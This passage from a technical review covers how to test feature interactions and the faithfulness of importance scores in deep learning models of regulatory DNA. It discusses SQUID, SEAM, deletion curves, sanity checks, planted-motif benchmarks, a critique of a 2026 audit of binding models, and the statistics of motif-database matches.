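Testing every pair of motifs soon takes a lot of computation. The 508 motifs from the fetal cell types described earlier form 128,778 pairs, before counting different spacings. *BaGGLS* (Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues, 2025) narrows down the candidates by fitting a regression to the importance scores of the motifs in each sequence, with an extra term for every pair, and shrinking most of the terms towards zero. The regression can only find associations in the sequences it is fitted to, so the pairs it selects still need testing by insertion or removal.

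### Spacing, order and orientation

Researchers test spacing by keeping A in place, inserting B at a range of distances, and calculating the interaction at each distance. They test order by putting B on the other side of A, and orientation in DNA by replacing B with its reverse complement, which is the same site read from the other strand. For example, TGACTCA becomes TGAGTCA.

Moving B also changes its distance from the centre of the input. A classifier trained on centred regions may respond less to B near the edge whether or not A is there, so the test needs a prediction with B alone at every position. Koo and Ploenzke mention another useful control, replacing B with a motif that shouldn't interact with A.

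ResidualBind's prediction was lower when two RBFOX1 sites were very close together, which makes physical sense because two proteins can't occupy the same space. BPNet, the model of Avsec and colleagues, responded more strongly to a site for the transcription factor Nanog when another Nanog site was nearby. Koo and Ploenzke report that these effects also depended on direction, and that Nanog sites showed a pattern repeating every 10.5 letters, about one turn of the double helix. A list of motifs would include Nanog but not these effects of spacing and direction.

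### Changing every pair of letters

Second-order mutagenesis applies the interaction formula to single letters. For every pair of positions, it changes each letter alone and both together. A 200-letter sequence has 19,900 pairs with nine combinations of replacements each, so it needs 179,100 double-mutant predictions, compared with 600 predictions for ordinary ISM. A 1,000-letter sequence needs about 4.5 million double-mutant predictions.

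Testing mutations one at a time can miss effects that appear only when they are combined. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, studied the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3 with a model that predicts where transcription starts. Two mutations had little effect separately, but together they created a CAAT box, a common promoter motif, which raised the predicted activity and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. The team found these mutations without testing every pair, by sorting randomly mutated copies of the promoter into 200 groups. They then tested each mutation alone and both together.

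*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* introduces Deep Feature Interaction Maps, an approach that needs less computation. It changes one letter or motif and records how the importance scores elsewhere in the sequence change, so a single new map of scores covers all possible partners of the changed letter or motif. However, Nagai and colleagues warn that what looks like an interaction in pairwise methods may partly consist of separate effects.

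### SQUID: fitting a simpler model

SQUID replaces the network with a simpler model that is accurate only around one sequence, called a local surrogate. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, describe three steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and record the network's prediction for each copy.
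2. Fit a simple model to these predictions.
3. Read the simple model's parameters as importance scores or interactions.

In its basic form, the surrogate adds up one effect per letter and passes the total through a curve:

φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(i, a) · x(i, a), and prediction = g(φ),

where x is the one-hot encoding, θ(i, a) is the effect of letter a at position i, and g is a curve fitted along with the effects. The surrogate also models how widely the network's predictions scatter around the curve. An extended version adds a term for every pair of letters.

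The curve allows for saturation. In a model of DNA accessibility, almost any two mutations in an AP-1 site reduced the prediction to near the background level, so further mutations could lower it only slightly. For one sequence, a surrogate without the curve explained 58% of the variation in the network's predictions, while SQUID explained 86%. In a sequence with three AP-1 sites, a pairwise surrogate without the curve also reported similar positive interactions between all the sites. With the curve, some interactions were positive and others negative. Those similar values had come from saturation, like the false interaction of 0.28 above.

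To see whether SQUID's scores predict the effects of real mutations, the team compared them with measurements of single-letter changes in 15 disease-related stretches of human DNA. With Enformer as the network, the average correlation with the measurements was 0.480 for SQUID, 0.450 for ISM and 0.298 for saliency maps. SQUID also did best with two other networks. This makes SQUID useful for predicting the effects of mutations, but it isn't evidence that SQUID describes the network more faithfully, because ISM already gives exactly what the network predicts for each change. SQUID probably did better because it averages over many copies, which smooths out the network's errors.

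SQUID needs many copies because any two specific mutations occur together in only about 110 of the 100,000 copies. Seitz and colleagues had difficulty fitting pairwise surrogates to sequences longer than about 100 letters; a 100-letter sequence has 4,950 pairs of positions. They recommend SQUID for close study of selected sequences rather than for whole genomes.

### SEAM: grouping the maps of mutated copies

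SEAM, the method behind the PIK3R3 result, also starts with mutated copies of one sequence, usually 100,000 at a mutation rate of 10%. It calculates an importance map for every copy and groups similar maps, whereas TF-MoDISco groups short stretches from different sequences. Because SEAM groups whole maps of the same sequence, each group shows a different set of motifs that the model could use in that sequence.

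The mutations in each group show why its copies were grouped together. If a position never varies within a group, its letter is necessary for the model to detect that set of motifs. If it varies about as much as expected from the mutation rate, it is irrelevant to the grouping. If it varies more, the group probably consists of copies in which mutations destroyed a motif. A mutation shared by every copy in a group may have created a motif.

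In a fly enhancer, SEAM found a single mutation that turned an activating AP-1 site into a site for TTK, a repressor, and greatly reduced the predicted activity. In another group, two mutations moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right and left the activity about the same. A removal experiment that used the TTK-creating mutation to disable the AP-1 site would overestimate the site's importance, since part of the drop came from the new repressor site.

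SEAM also separates the motifs from a diffuse signal that hardly changes between groups. At one human promoter, this signal followed GC content. Seitz and colleagues think it reflects real biology, because models trained on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data gave similar results. The agreement makes an artefact of one enzyme unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a bias that both assays share, such as better recovery of GC-rich DNA.

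SEAM depends on importance maps, so it can miss interactions that the maps miss. It also covers only what a few mutations can reach from the starting sequence.

### Limits of experiments on a model

Averaging over 1,000 backgrounds removes chance effects but not problems they all share. If the model was trained only on real DNA, its response to random DNA may be unreliable. If it was trained with shuffled sequences as negatives, it may classify a shuffled background as negative whether or not the motif is there. Real negative sequences, which Koo and colleagues suggest for ChIP-seq classifiers, are closer to the training data but may share other motifs that affect the result.

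The best precaution is to use several kinds of background. Koo and colleagues tried seven: sequences drawn from the average letter frequencies at each position, two kinds of shuffle, and real sequences from each quarter of the range of binding strengths. Their conclusions held for all seven. But they point out that the RNAs in their dataset were diverse by design, so nearly any random sequence resembled the training data. Genomic classifiers may be more sensitive to the choice of background.

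These experiments also test only the patterns that researchers choose to try. Inserting every motif from a list would not reveal that the model relies on a pattern missing from it. Koo and Ploenzke therefore recommend using importance maps to find candidate patterns and experiments on the model to measure their effects.

As in a randomised trial, the researcher decides which sequences get the motif and keeps everything else the same, so the measured change in output is a causal effect, but only on the model. Koo and colleagues found that adding GCGCGC near the end of the RNA (the 3′ end) raised the predictions for sequences with a binding site in nearly all of their 244 experiments, so the models do use this feature. Its origin is unknown, and many steps in the laboratory procedure could have produced it. More insertions into the same models can't show whether the proteins respond to it too.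 That would take a laboratory experiment with the same change to real RNA.

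## Measuring whether importance scores reflect the model

Editing a sequence shows directly how the model responds to that edit. An importance map summarizes many possible edits, and it can misrepresent the model. Nobody knows exactly which positions a trained network uses, so researchers rely on indirect tests to check the map. Each of these tests can pass an unfaithful map, and most can also fail a faithful one.

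### Agreement between scoring methods

The easiest test is to score the same sequences with several methods and compare the maps. Spearman's rank correlation ranks all the positions in each map by score and correlates the ranks. Jaccard similarity compares only the top positions, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. If two top-20 lists share 13 positions, about two thirds of each list, they contain 27 different positions between them, so the similarity is 13/27, or 0.48.

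Rank correlation can be low even when two methods identify the same important positions. Suppose both methods rank the same 20 motif letters highest in a 500-letter sequence, but each independently orders those 20 letters, and the other 480, at random. The motif makes up 4% of the positions, and the expected correlation is only 3 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.12, because it depends mostly on the 480 background positions. The Jaccard similarity of the two top-20 sets would be 1.

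Methods should also disagree when they measure different things. If a sequence has two redundant copies of a motif, for example, a low ISM score and a high DeepLIFT score for each copy are both correct. Agreement doesn't prove that scores are faithful to the model, because related methods can share an error, as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule do when a prediction needs two motifs at once.

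### Agreement between training runs

Another test is to train the same network from several random seeds and compare the importance maps. This detects scores that depend on chance, including the random weights the network starts with. In their work on correcting gradients, Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger starting weights increased the arbitrary part of the gradient, which has nothing to do with real DNA.

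Two networks' importance maps can also differ because the networks use different features. If either of two motifs is enough to recognise the bound sequences, one network may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, and both maps would be right. Removing each motif and comparing the two networks' predictions would show this. Comparing maps can also miss errors that all the networks share, because networks trained on the same biased data will often learn the same shortcut and produce similar maps.

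Some networks give cleaner saliency maps than others, so one can choose a network partly for its maps. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) trained 390 convolutional networks on artificial sequences with planted motifs. The networks differed in their first-layer activation and in how training discouraged overfitting. The team kept the 327 networks with an AUC above 0.97. They measured map quality by dividing the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. Map quality varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy.

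With real data the motif positions are unknown, so the team proposed two scores that don't need them. Both assume that real motifs recur in many maps while noise doesn't. The simpler one works as follows:

1. In each map, mark the top 10% of positions and extend each marked stretch by two letters.
2. Count the six-letter words in the marked stretches of all sequences.
3. Measure how far their frequencies differ from those in the whole sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a word's frequency in the marked stretches and q its frequency overall.

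The divergence is close to zero if the marked stretches are random, and about 5 bits if one word makes up half of them and all 4,096 words are equally common overall. The second score measures whether the corrected gradients, averaged over three neighbouring positions, cluster around certain combinations of letters.

Both scores rose with map quality on the artificial data, though not perfectly. The team then applied the scores to 26 existing networks that predict accessibility, using 3,968 saliency maps for one human cell line. The most accurate networks didn't have the most consistent maps. Some networks that were nearly as accurate differed widely in consistency, and the more consistent ones showed known motifs more clearly.

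A consistency score can't distinguish a binding site from an enzyme preference, because both recur. Majdandzic and colleagues also point out that a model that learns a few features well will score higher than one that learns many. The scores therefore seem most useful for choosing between networks that are about equally accurate and have already passed the checks for shortcuts. They help find a network that is easier to explain, but the messy maps of a rejected network may have accurately reflected how that network works.

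### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests whether the highest-scoring positions support the prediction. One removes positions in order of score, starting with the highest, and plots the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion curve starts with every position removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

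Suppose four positions contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to a logit of 6:

| Order of deletion | Logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contribution first | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Lowest contribution first | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 4 |

Papers usually report the area under the curve, which corresponds to the average here. This area means little without the same measurement for positions deleted in random order. A method that averaged 2.9 would be hardly better than chance, although its curve would still fall to zero. Even random deletion does substantial damage in DNA, since deleting a tenth of the positions removes about two letters from a 19-letter site.

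The result depends on what replaces the deleted letters. A common choice is N, the symbol for an unknown letter, which software often encodes as a row of zeros. As when removing a motif, this unfamiliar input can lower the output even if the deleted letters were unimportant, so it is safer to substitute random letters and average the output over many replacements.

The type of replacement can also determine which method scores best. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes this point about models that read a person's genetic variants. Resetting variants one by one favours methods that score each variant independently. Moving the altered genotype to the nearest one observed in a real person favours the paper's own method, which makes the same assumption. The paper therefore reports both tests and bases its main claim on the first, which is biased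 against its method. For sequences, a sensible equivalent would be to report deletion results using both N and random letters as replacements.

Two methods with the same deletion result can still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes. Removing the input each method ranked highest changed the network's decision about equally often, with rates differing by no more than 0.02, yet the methods disagreed about which family of features mattered most. Similarly, in a sequence with several strong motifs, more than one ranking could produce a steep deletion curve.

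### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't alter the input but replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, the method can't be describing what the network learned. The main version randomises the layers one after another, from last to first. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them (over 95% training accuracy), then compares its maps with those of the original network.

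In the experiments, which used images, plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without training. This result matters for DNA too, because seqgra, the simulation toolkit of Krismer and colleagues, offers guided backpropagation among its scoring methods. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP respond to randomised weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

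For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the absolute scores still correlated with the originals after several layers had been randomised, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The eight-letter network from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose we replace its two final weights, both 0.5, with random ones, −0.3 and 0.2, and leave the filter alone:

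| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, final layer random | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The two maps' absolute scores have a correlation of 0.94, while their signed scores have a correlation of −0.12. The filter still detects TGA, so the same letters stand out, but with the random final layer a full match now lowers the predicted binding. Both maps are correct, but a researcher looking only at absolute scores would wrongly conclude that the method doesn't depend on the weights.

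*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason why faithful maps should be partly similar before and after a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights. A faithful map must therefore give that part a low score in both cases. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely change the output.

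They also show that noise does very well in this test, because two maps of pure noise have nothing in common. A method that produced random numbers would therefore seem perfectly sensitive to the weights. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, a form of deletion test, guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The two kinds of test thus ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders.

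This makes weight randomisation a poor way to rank methods, but it can still expose a method whose scores don't depend on the model. For an ordinary convolutional classifier, it seems best to randomise every layer, including the filters, and to compare signed scores. If the scores barely change, they are useless as an explanation. A large change is only weak evidence that the method works, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

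### Planted motifs

If researchers build the sequences themselves, they know where every motif is. The seqgra tool labels each position as part of a rule or as background, and gives the network only the sequences and their classes. The rules range from a fixed word in the middle of the sequence to two motifs whose spacing differs between classes. *inMOTIFin* (2025) describes a newer tool for planting motifs, which its developers tried on a network that recognises GATA and TAL motifs.

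The planted positions show where the motifs are, which may differ from the positions the network uses. For example, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues planted three to five motifs from a certain set in each positive sequence, but three were enough to classify it as positive. A network could ignore some of the extra motifs without losing accuracy, and a faithful map would then give those motifs low scores. The test works best when the classifier is nearly perfect and needs every planted motif.

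Artificial sequences can also be too easy. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, built theirs from real accessible regions in five human cell types:

1. Find motifs that are enriched in regions accessible in one cell type, compared with regions accessible only in others.
2. Locate every match to these motifs in both classes.
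3. Shuffle each positive sequence, preserving letter pairs, and put the matches back in their original places.
4. For each negative sequence, use a shuffled positive as the background, and insert the negative's own matches in their original places.
5. Scan all the sequences again for motifs that the shuffling created by chance.

The motifs keep their natural positions and neighbours, and the negatives contain them too, so the network can't classify a sequence by detecting a single motif. Using the same kind of background for both classes removes the difference in GC content. Prakash and colleagues then adapted two existing convolutional networks, Basset and Beluga, to each dataset and compared 19 versions of the scoring methods. They measured how well the absolute scores separated motif positions from the rest in the 10,000 training sequences with the strongest positive predictions.

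DeepLIFT did best and ISM usually came second. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input. The likely cause is the unnatural inputs on the line between the reference and the actual sequence, because using more points on the line didn't help and the model's output sometimes moved away from its final value along it. For DeepLIFT, shuffled sequences that kept the letter-pair counts were better references than zeros or average letter frequencies, and adding more shuffles helped up to about 20. The choice between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules mattered much less.

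The clearest failure was a method based on GradCAM, which comes from image recognition. GradCAM gives each filter a single weight, its average gradient over all positions, and multiplies that by the filter's activation at each position. An earlier study had found that a version of it worked well on sequences with one six-letter motif planted at random. Prakash and colleagues got poor results on their realistic data, which is a good reason to distrust a method that has passed only easy simulations. The results were especially poor with Beluga, whose first-layer filters are only eight letters wide. A single weight per filter can't represent how several such filters combine to recognise a longer motif, or how the effect of a match can depend on its position. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient did much better for Beluga.

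ISM's second place is harder to interpret. Saturation may have made ISM miss some motifs that the network used. But the sites counted as correct came from a motif-finding program, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of them may lack the surrounding sequence they need to have an effect. If so, low ISM scores for those sites would be correct. The classifiers had AUCs of only 0.77 to 0.85, so they may well have made no use of many planted sites. A method that recovers more of the planted letters is therefore not necessarily more faithful to the network.

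### Planted variants and decoys in genotypes

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted known answers among real data. They used fully connected networks, without convolutions, to predict height. The inputs were genotypes rather than sequences, listing the variants that each of about 300,000 people carried at more than half a million places in the genome.

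They measured recall by adding 400 artificial variants related to height and calculating the share that ranked in the top 1% by importance. To measure precision, they gave each real variant a decoy, made by shuffling the variant's values between people. The number of decoys in the top group estimates how many of the real variants in it are irrelevant. For example, with 10,000 real variants and 1,000 decoys in the top group, the estimated precision is 1 − 1,000/10,000 = 0.9. They measured stability by training ten networks and dividing the standard deviation of each variant's score by the mean score.

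| Method | Recall, top 1% | Precision, top 1% | Typical relative variation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Saliency had the best combined score, but results varied widely by type of variant. Every method found all the variants with simple additive effects, but only about a fifth of those that acted in pairs. A standard statistical test that checks one variant at a time ranked none of these pairs in its top 1%.

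The reference may explain much of the gap between methods. It was the most common genotype at each position, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients score a position zero for anyone who has that genotype. A variant that few people carry therefore gets a low average score. SmoothGrad's noise removes exact matches to the reference, which is probably part of why it helped these two methods so much.

The ranking for stability also depends on the measure. Saliency scores varied least between networks relative to their size, but most in absolute terms, more than three times as much as the other methods' scores. Reynolds and Pan's measures would suit sequence models, with shuffled sequences as decoys, but their ranking of methods may not carry over. In a genotype, a given input always stands for the same variant, so its scores can be averaged over many people, whereas a motif can appear anywhere in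 a sequence, so its scores can't be averaged by position in the same way.

### The 2026 audit

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used several of these tests together to audit transcription factor binding models, and also surveyed published papers. Of the five factors they chose, CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy. They chose SP1 and TBP to test for confusion with base composition, because SP1 binds in GC-rich DNA and TBP in AT-rich DNA, and GATA1 to test precision, because its motif is only about six letters long.

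The positives were bound regions from ChIP-seq, centred on the strongest signal. The negatives were unbound stretches of genome matched for length and chromosome. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models already trained on large amounts of DNA: DNABERT-2, a transformer; HyenaDNA, which uses very long convolutions; and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), a hybrid. They held out chromosome 9 for testing.

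They then applied five scoring methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for randomly altered copies of a sequence. The categorical Jacobian changes the letter at each position and measures how the model's predicted letters at other positions respond.

Averaged over all models and factors, the rank correlation between two methods' importance scores ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for ISM and LIME. The highest Jaccard similarity between two methods' top 20 positions was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

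In the deletion test, the team replaced letters with N in the order each method ranked them and tracked the predicted probability. For CTCF and NTv3, ISM's ranking lowered the probability fastest, followed by those of LIME and integrated gradients, while those of DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian lowered it most slowly. Most of the difference appeared within the first 20 to 50 positions. For most factors, integrated gradients had the best area under the deletion curve, though the area varied a lot between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the area was close to 1 for every method because the probability hardly fell. The insertion test gave similar results, which were clearly worse for SP1 than for the other factors.

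**Overlap with known sites.** Like Han and Kim, the team took the highest-scoring window as long as the motif and measured its overlap with a site listed in UniBind, a database of binding sites. The results for NTv3 were:

| | CTCF | MAX | GATA1 | SP1 | TBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.950 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.872 | 0.853 |
| Typical overlap (median) | Above 0.5 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian | Near 0 | Near 0 |
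| Sequences with a listed site, in all data | 42,736 | 31,557 | 10,404 | 1,808 | 2,313 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that explanations of genomic models are often inconsistent, unfaithful to the model and biologically misleading.

### Testing the audit's conclusions

The methods did disagree, but less than the scores make it seem. A Jaccard similarity of 0.494 corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, although the paper describes it as agreement on fewer than half. Two random sets of 20 positions in a 500-letter sequence would share fewer than one on average. The rank correlations cover every position, so background noise lowers them. The categorical Jacobian measures how the model predicts letters, not how it classifies binding, so there is little reason to expect it to agree with the other four methods. The averages also include DNABERT-2's model for MAX, which had an accuracy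 of only 0.587, so there may have been little in it to explain.

These methods are still not interchangeable. LIME and ISM both measure how predictions respond to altered sequences, yet their correlation was only 0.373. A single map shows only one method's result, and another reasonable choice of method could have highlighted different letters.

The deletion results show that the methods differ in how well they predict the effect of masking with N, which isn't enough to call any of them unfaithful. The test probably favours ISM and LIME, which also work by altering the input, and N is an unnatural input for a model trained on real DNA. DNABERT-2 reads DNA in chunks of several letters, so one N can also change how it divides up the neighbouring letters. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing deletion curves with random masking but don't report that comparison for the audit, so we can't tell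 how much better than chance any method did.

The SP1 and TBP curves are even less informative about the scores. If a model identifies SP1-bound regions by their GC content, the evidence is spread over hundreds of letters, so no ranking could produce a steep fall and a perfectly faithful map would get the same poor result. Using the probability instead of the logit makes this worse, because the probability saturates.

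Base composition is also a likely reason for the poor overlap. The negatives were matched for length and chromosome but not for GC content, so a classifier could separate many SP1-bound regions from them without recognising an SP1 site. NTv3 classified 87% of the SP1 test sequences correctly, yet every method's best window nearly always missed the listed site. We would expect this if the model had learned to rely on composition and the importance maps were accurate. Han and Kim's poor result for SP1 may have the same cause. Composition may therefore have confounded the models, whereas Zhou and colleagues conclude that it confounds the explanations.

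An incomplete site list could also explain some of the poor results. If half the sequences are positives, about 83% of the positives for CTCF have a listed site, compared with 23% for SP1 and 11% for TBP. Sequences without a listed site are left out of the test, so they don't lower the overlap directly, but their number suggests that the list is least complete for SP1 and TBP, the two factors with the worst results. A GC-rich region can contain several possible SP1 sites, and a window on an unlisted one counts as a complete miss. For MAX, the test may have been harder than intended because the core of its motif, CACGTG, has only six letters.

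The practical warning still holds despite these objections. In these models, the highest-scoring stretch was a poor guide to where SP1 and TBP bind, whatever the reason, and a few good examples would have hidden that. The good results for CTCF also hold, since faulty scores would be unlikely to peak at its binding site so often by chance. For SP1 and TBP, it remains unproven that the explanations misrepresent the models.

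It is also uncertain how far the audit applies to small convolutional classifiers, which read single letters and usually train from scratch on one task. In the realistic simulations of Prakash and colleagues, DeepLIFT did better than its middling results in the audit would suggest. But the 327 small networks described above show that accurate convolutional classifiers can also have poor maps. These classifiers should therefore be put through the audit's tests rather than judged by its numbers.

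An experiment on the models could settle the SP1 question. It would replace the listed site in each positive sequence with random letters, separately shuffle everything except the site, and compare how the two changes affect the logit. If replacing the site lowered the logit sharply, the maps missed a site that the model uses. If only shuffling the surroundings had a large effect, the maps correctly left out the site, which the model had not learned to recognise. Shuffling keeps the GC content, so if neither change had much effect, the next step would be to vary the GC content.

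## Comparing explanations with known biology

A comparison with known biology tests the explanation and the model together, so a mismatch could come from an error in either, and a match may be due to chance. Matching motifs to a database is the easiest check and the weakest. Overlap with known binding sites is a stronger check because the positions must also be correct. The strongest check is to change the DNA in a laboratory and see whether the cell responds as the model predicts.

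Zhou and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,575 papers that explained machine-learning models in genomics. In nearly half of the papers, researchers judged the explanations by eye, and most papers reported only one to three successes. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the findings.

### What a match in a motif database means

The usual program for matching motifs is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*. It slides the new motif along each motif in the database, in both orientations, and measures how similar the overlapping columns are. For each alignment, it calculates how often columns drawn at random from the database would fit at least as well. It keeps the smallest of these probabilities, p*, and corrects it for the number of alignments it tried, N:

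p = 1 − (1 − p*)^N.

Two eight-letter motifs can overlap in 15 ways in each orientation, so N is 30. If the best alignment has a p* of 0.0001, the p-value of the match is 0.003. This p-value applies to a single database motif, but Tomtom compares the new motif with all of them, so the E-value multiplies p by the number of motifs in the database. With the 1,019 vertebrate motifs in JASPAR, E is about 3, so a meaningless motif would have about three matches this good on average.

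The same calculation shows why p < 0.05 is a poor cutoff. Searching one motif against a collection of 800 would give about 800 × 0.05 = 40 chance matches. *FABIAN-variant 2026*, which describes software for predicting how genetic variants affect binding, combines 39,025 matrices for human transcription factors. Searching one motif against that collection with the same cutoff would give nearly 2,000 chance matches.

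A match's q-value is the estimated share of chance matches among all matches at least as good. If 60 of 800 motifs match at p < 0.05 and we expect 40 by chance, q is about 0.67. Tomtom, part of the MEME Suite, lists every match with a q-value up to 0.5 by default, according to the suite's manual. Up to half of such a list may be chance matches, so it isn't enough for a paper to say that Tomtom "found" a match.

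An E-value covers only one search. Someone who searches with 50 meaningless motifs and accepts E-values below 0.1 should expect about five matches.

The p-values are fairly accurate. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the columns of 292 known motifs, ran 1,000 searches, and found that the p-values were rarely wrong by more than a factor of two. But the false motifs that networks produce may not resemble shuffled ones. For example, a run of Gs and Cs that a network learned from GC content may match several real motifs with a low E-value.

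Short queries are especially likely to match motifs by chance. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* matched single 12-letter importance peaks to the vertebrate motifs of JASPAR 2024 with a cutoff of p < 0.01. That release had 879 such motifs, so up to nine would be expected to match each peak by chance, or somewhat fewer because the study ignored motifs shorter than seven letters. The study also required a high importance score, which helps show that the model uses the site, but not which protein binds there. Matching a motif averaged from many peaks is safer than matching the peaks one by one, since averaging reduces noise.

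Even an excellent match usually identifies a family of proteins rather than a single protein. Ovek Baydar and colleagues note that transcription factors of the same structural family often have very similar motifs, and they summarise the 1,019 vertebrate motifs as 233 family motifs. If the best match is GATA3 and the second best is GATA1, the order means very little. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as which of the proteins the cell makes or where ChIP-seq finds them. Reporting "a GATA-type motif" is more accurate than reporting "GATA3".

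One protein can also have several motifs. *HOCOMOCO in 2024* describes another large database, with 1,443 matrices for 949 human factors, including separate subtypes for some of them. Its curators removed common artefacts from the candidate motifs, so a match in a curated database like this gives some protection against reporting a laboratory artefact. The model may still be using a real motif for the wrong reason.

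### Overlap with known binding sites

Importance scores can be compared with the position of a known binding site. Suppose a 600-letter sequence has one known 20-letter site, well away from the ends. A random 20-letter window can start at 581 positions, and at 39 of these it overlaps the site by at least one letter. The chance of an overlap is therefore 39/581, or 6.7%. If an explanation gives three independent windows and any overlap counts as success, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.067)³, or 19%.

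The rate depends heavily on the length of the sequence and on what counts as a hit:

| Sequence length | Random windows | Chance of any overlap | Chance that a window covers at least half the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 600 | 3 | 19% | 10% |
| 200 | 1 | 22% | 12% |
| 200 | 3 | 52% | 31% |

Binding sites and importance peaks both tend to be near the middle of bound regions, and these figures are not adjusted for this. A better baseline compares the importance peaks of each sequence with the known sites of a different sequence. This keeps the number, length and typical position of the peaks, and removes only the pairing of peaks with sites from the same sequence.

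A study of the bacterium *E. coli* shows why the baseline matters. In *Predictive modeling of gene expression and localization of DNA binding site*, Karshenas, Röschinger and Garcia (2026) looked for binding sites that control 95 operons, which are groups of genes that the cell switches on together. They used data from an experiment that randomly mutated 10% of the letters in a 160-letter region at the start of each operon and measured the activity of each mutated copy. They trained a separate convolutional classifier for each operon to predict whether a copy had no, low or high activity. They then averaged the saliency maps of the test sequences, smoothed the result, and called a binding site wherever the processed score stayed more than one standard deviation above its mean for at least ten letters.

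This gave 172 predicted sites. RegulonDB lists 112 sites in the same regions, counting promoters as well as transcription factor sites. The method found 99 of them (88.4%) and missed 13, mostly in regions with several sites. The other 73 predicted sites are new and may be real, since researchers have mapped binding sites for only about a third of *E. coli* genes.

The main text gives no chance rate to compare with the 88.4%. There were 172 calls in 95 regions, or nearly two per region. If the calls and the known sites were all 20 letters long, at least one of two random calls would overlap a given site roughly 48% of the time. If the calls were 30 letters long, this would rise to roughly 61%. Promoters also lie at nearly the same distance from the start of every operon, so a method that always marked that position would find many of them. The result still looks better than chance, but by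 much less than 88.4% suggests.

The procedure can also count a stretch with unusually low saliency as a site, because it subtracts the mean from the saliency scores and then takes absolute values. The average accuracy of 79.8% may be too high. The team copied some of the data to balance the three classes, apparently before dividing it into training and test sets, so the same sequence could be in both. That might help explain why networks trained to predict the exact level of activity did so badly, with an average R² of 0.06. Such a leak wouldn't by itself improve the overlap with RegulonDB, because the networks weren't trained on the list of known sites.

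Importance scores can also match known binding positions even when we are mistaken about what the model uses. Rockenbach and colleagues compared the importance scores of their plant model with DAP-seq data, which show where purified proteins bind to DNA outside the cell. The comparison covered 15 families of transcription factors that prefer certain positions near genes. Agreement was strongest for HSF, AP2/EREBP and C2C2-GATA, three families that tend to bind just after the start of the gene.

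They then inserted motifs of each family at different positions and measured the model's response. As controls, they used scrambled motifs with the same letters. Inserting C2C2-GATA motifs raised the predicted gene activity only when the motifs were placed just after the start of the gene, as in earlier laboratory experiments. AP2/EREBP motifs also raised it there, but reversed or scrambled versions had 42% to 119% of the effect of the intact motif, so the model was apparently responding mostly to their high GC content. Its importance scores agreed with the measured binding positions even though it hardly recognised the motif. For another family, TCP, the reversed and scrambled versions had only 8% to 23% of the effect, so the model did seem to recognise the TCP motif itself.

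### Changing the DNA in the laboratory

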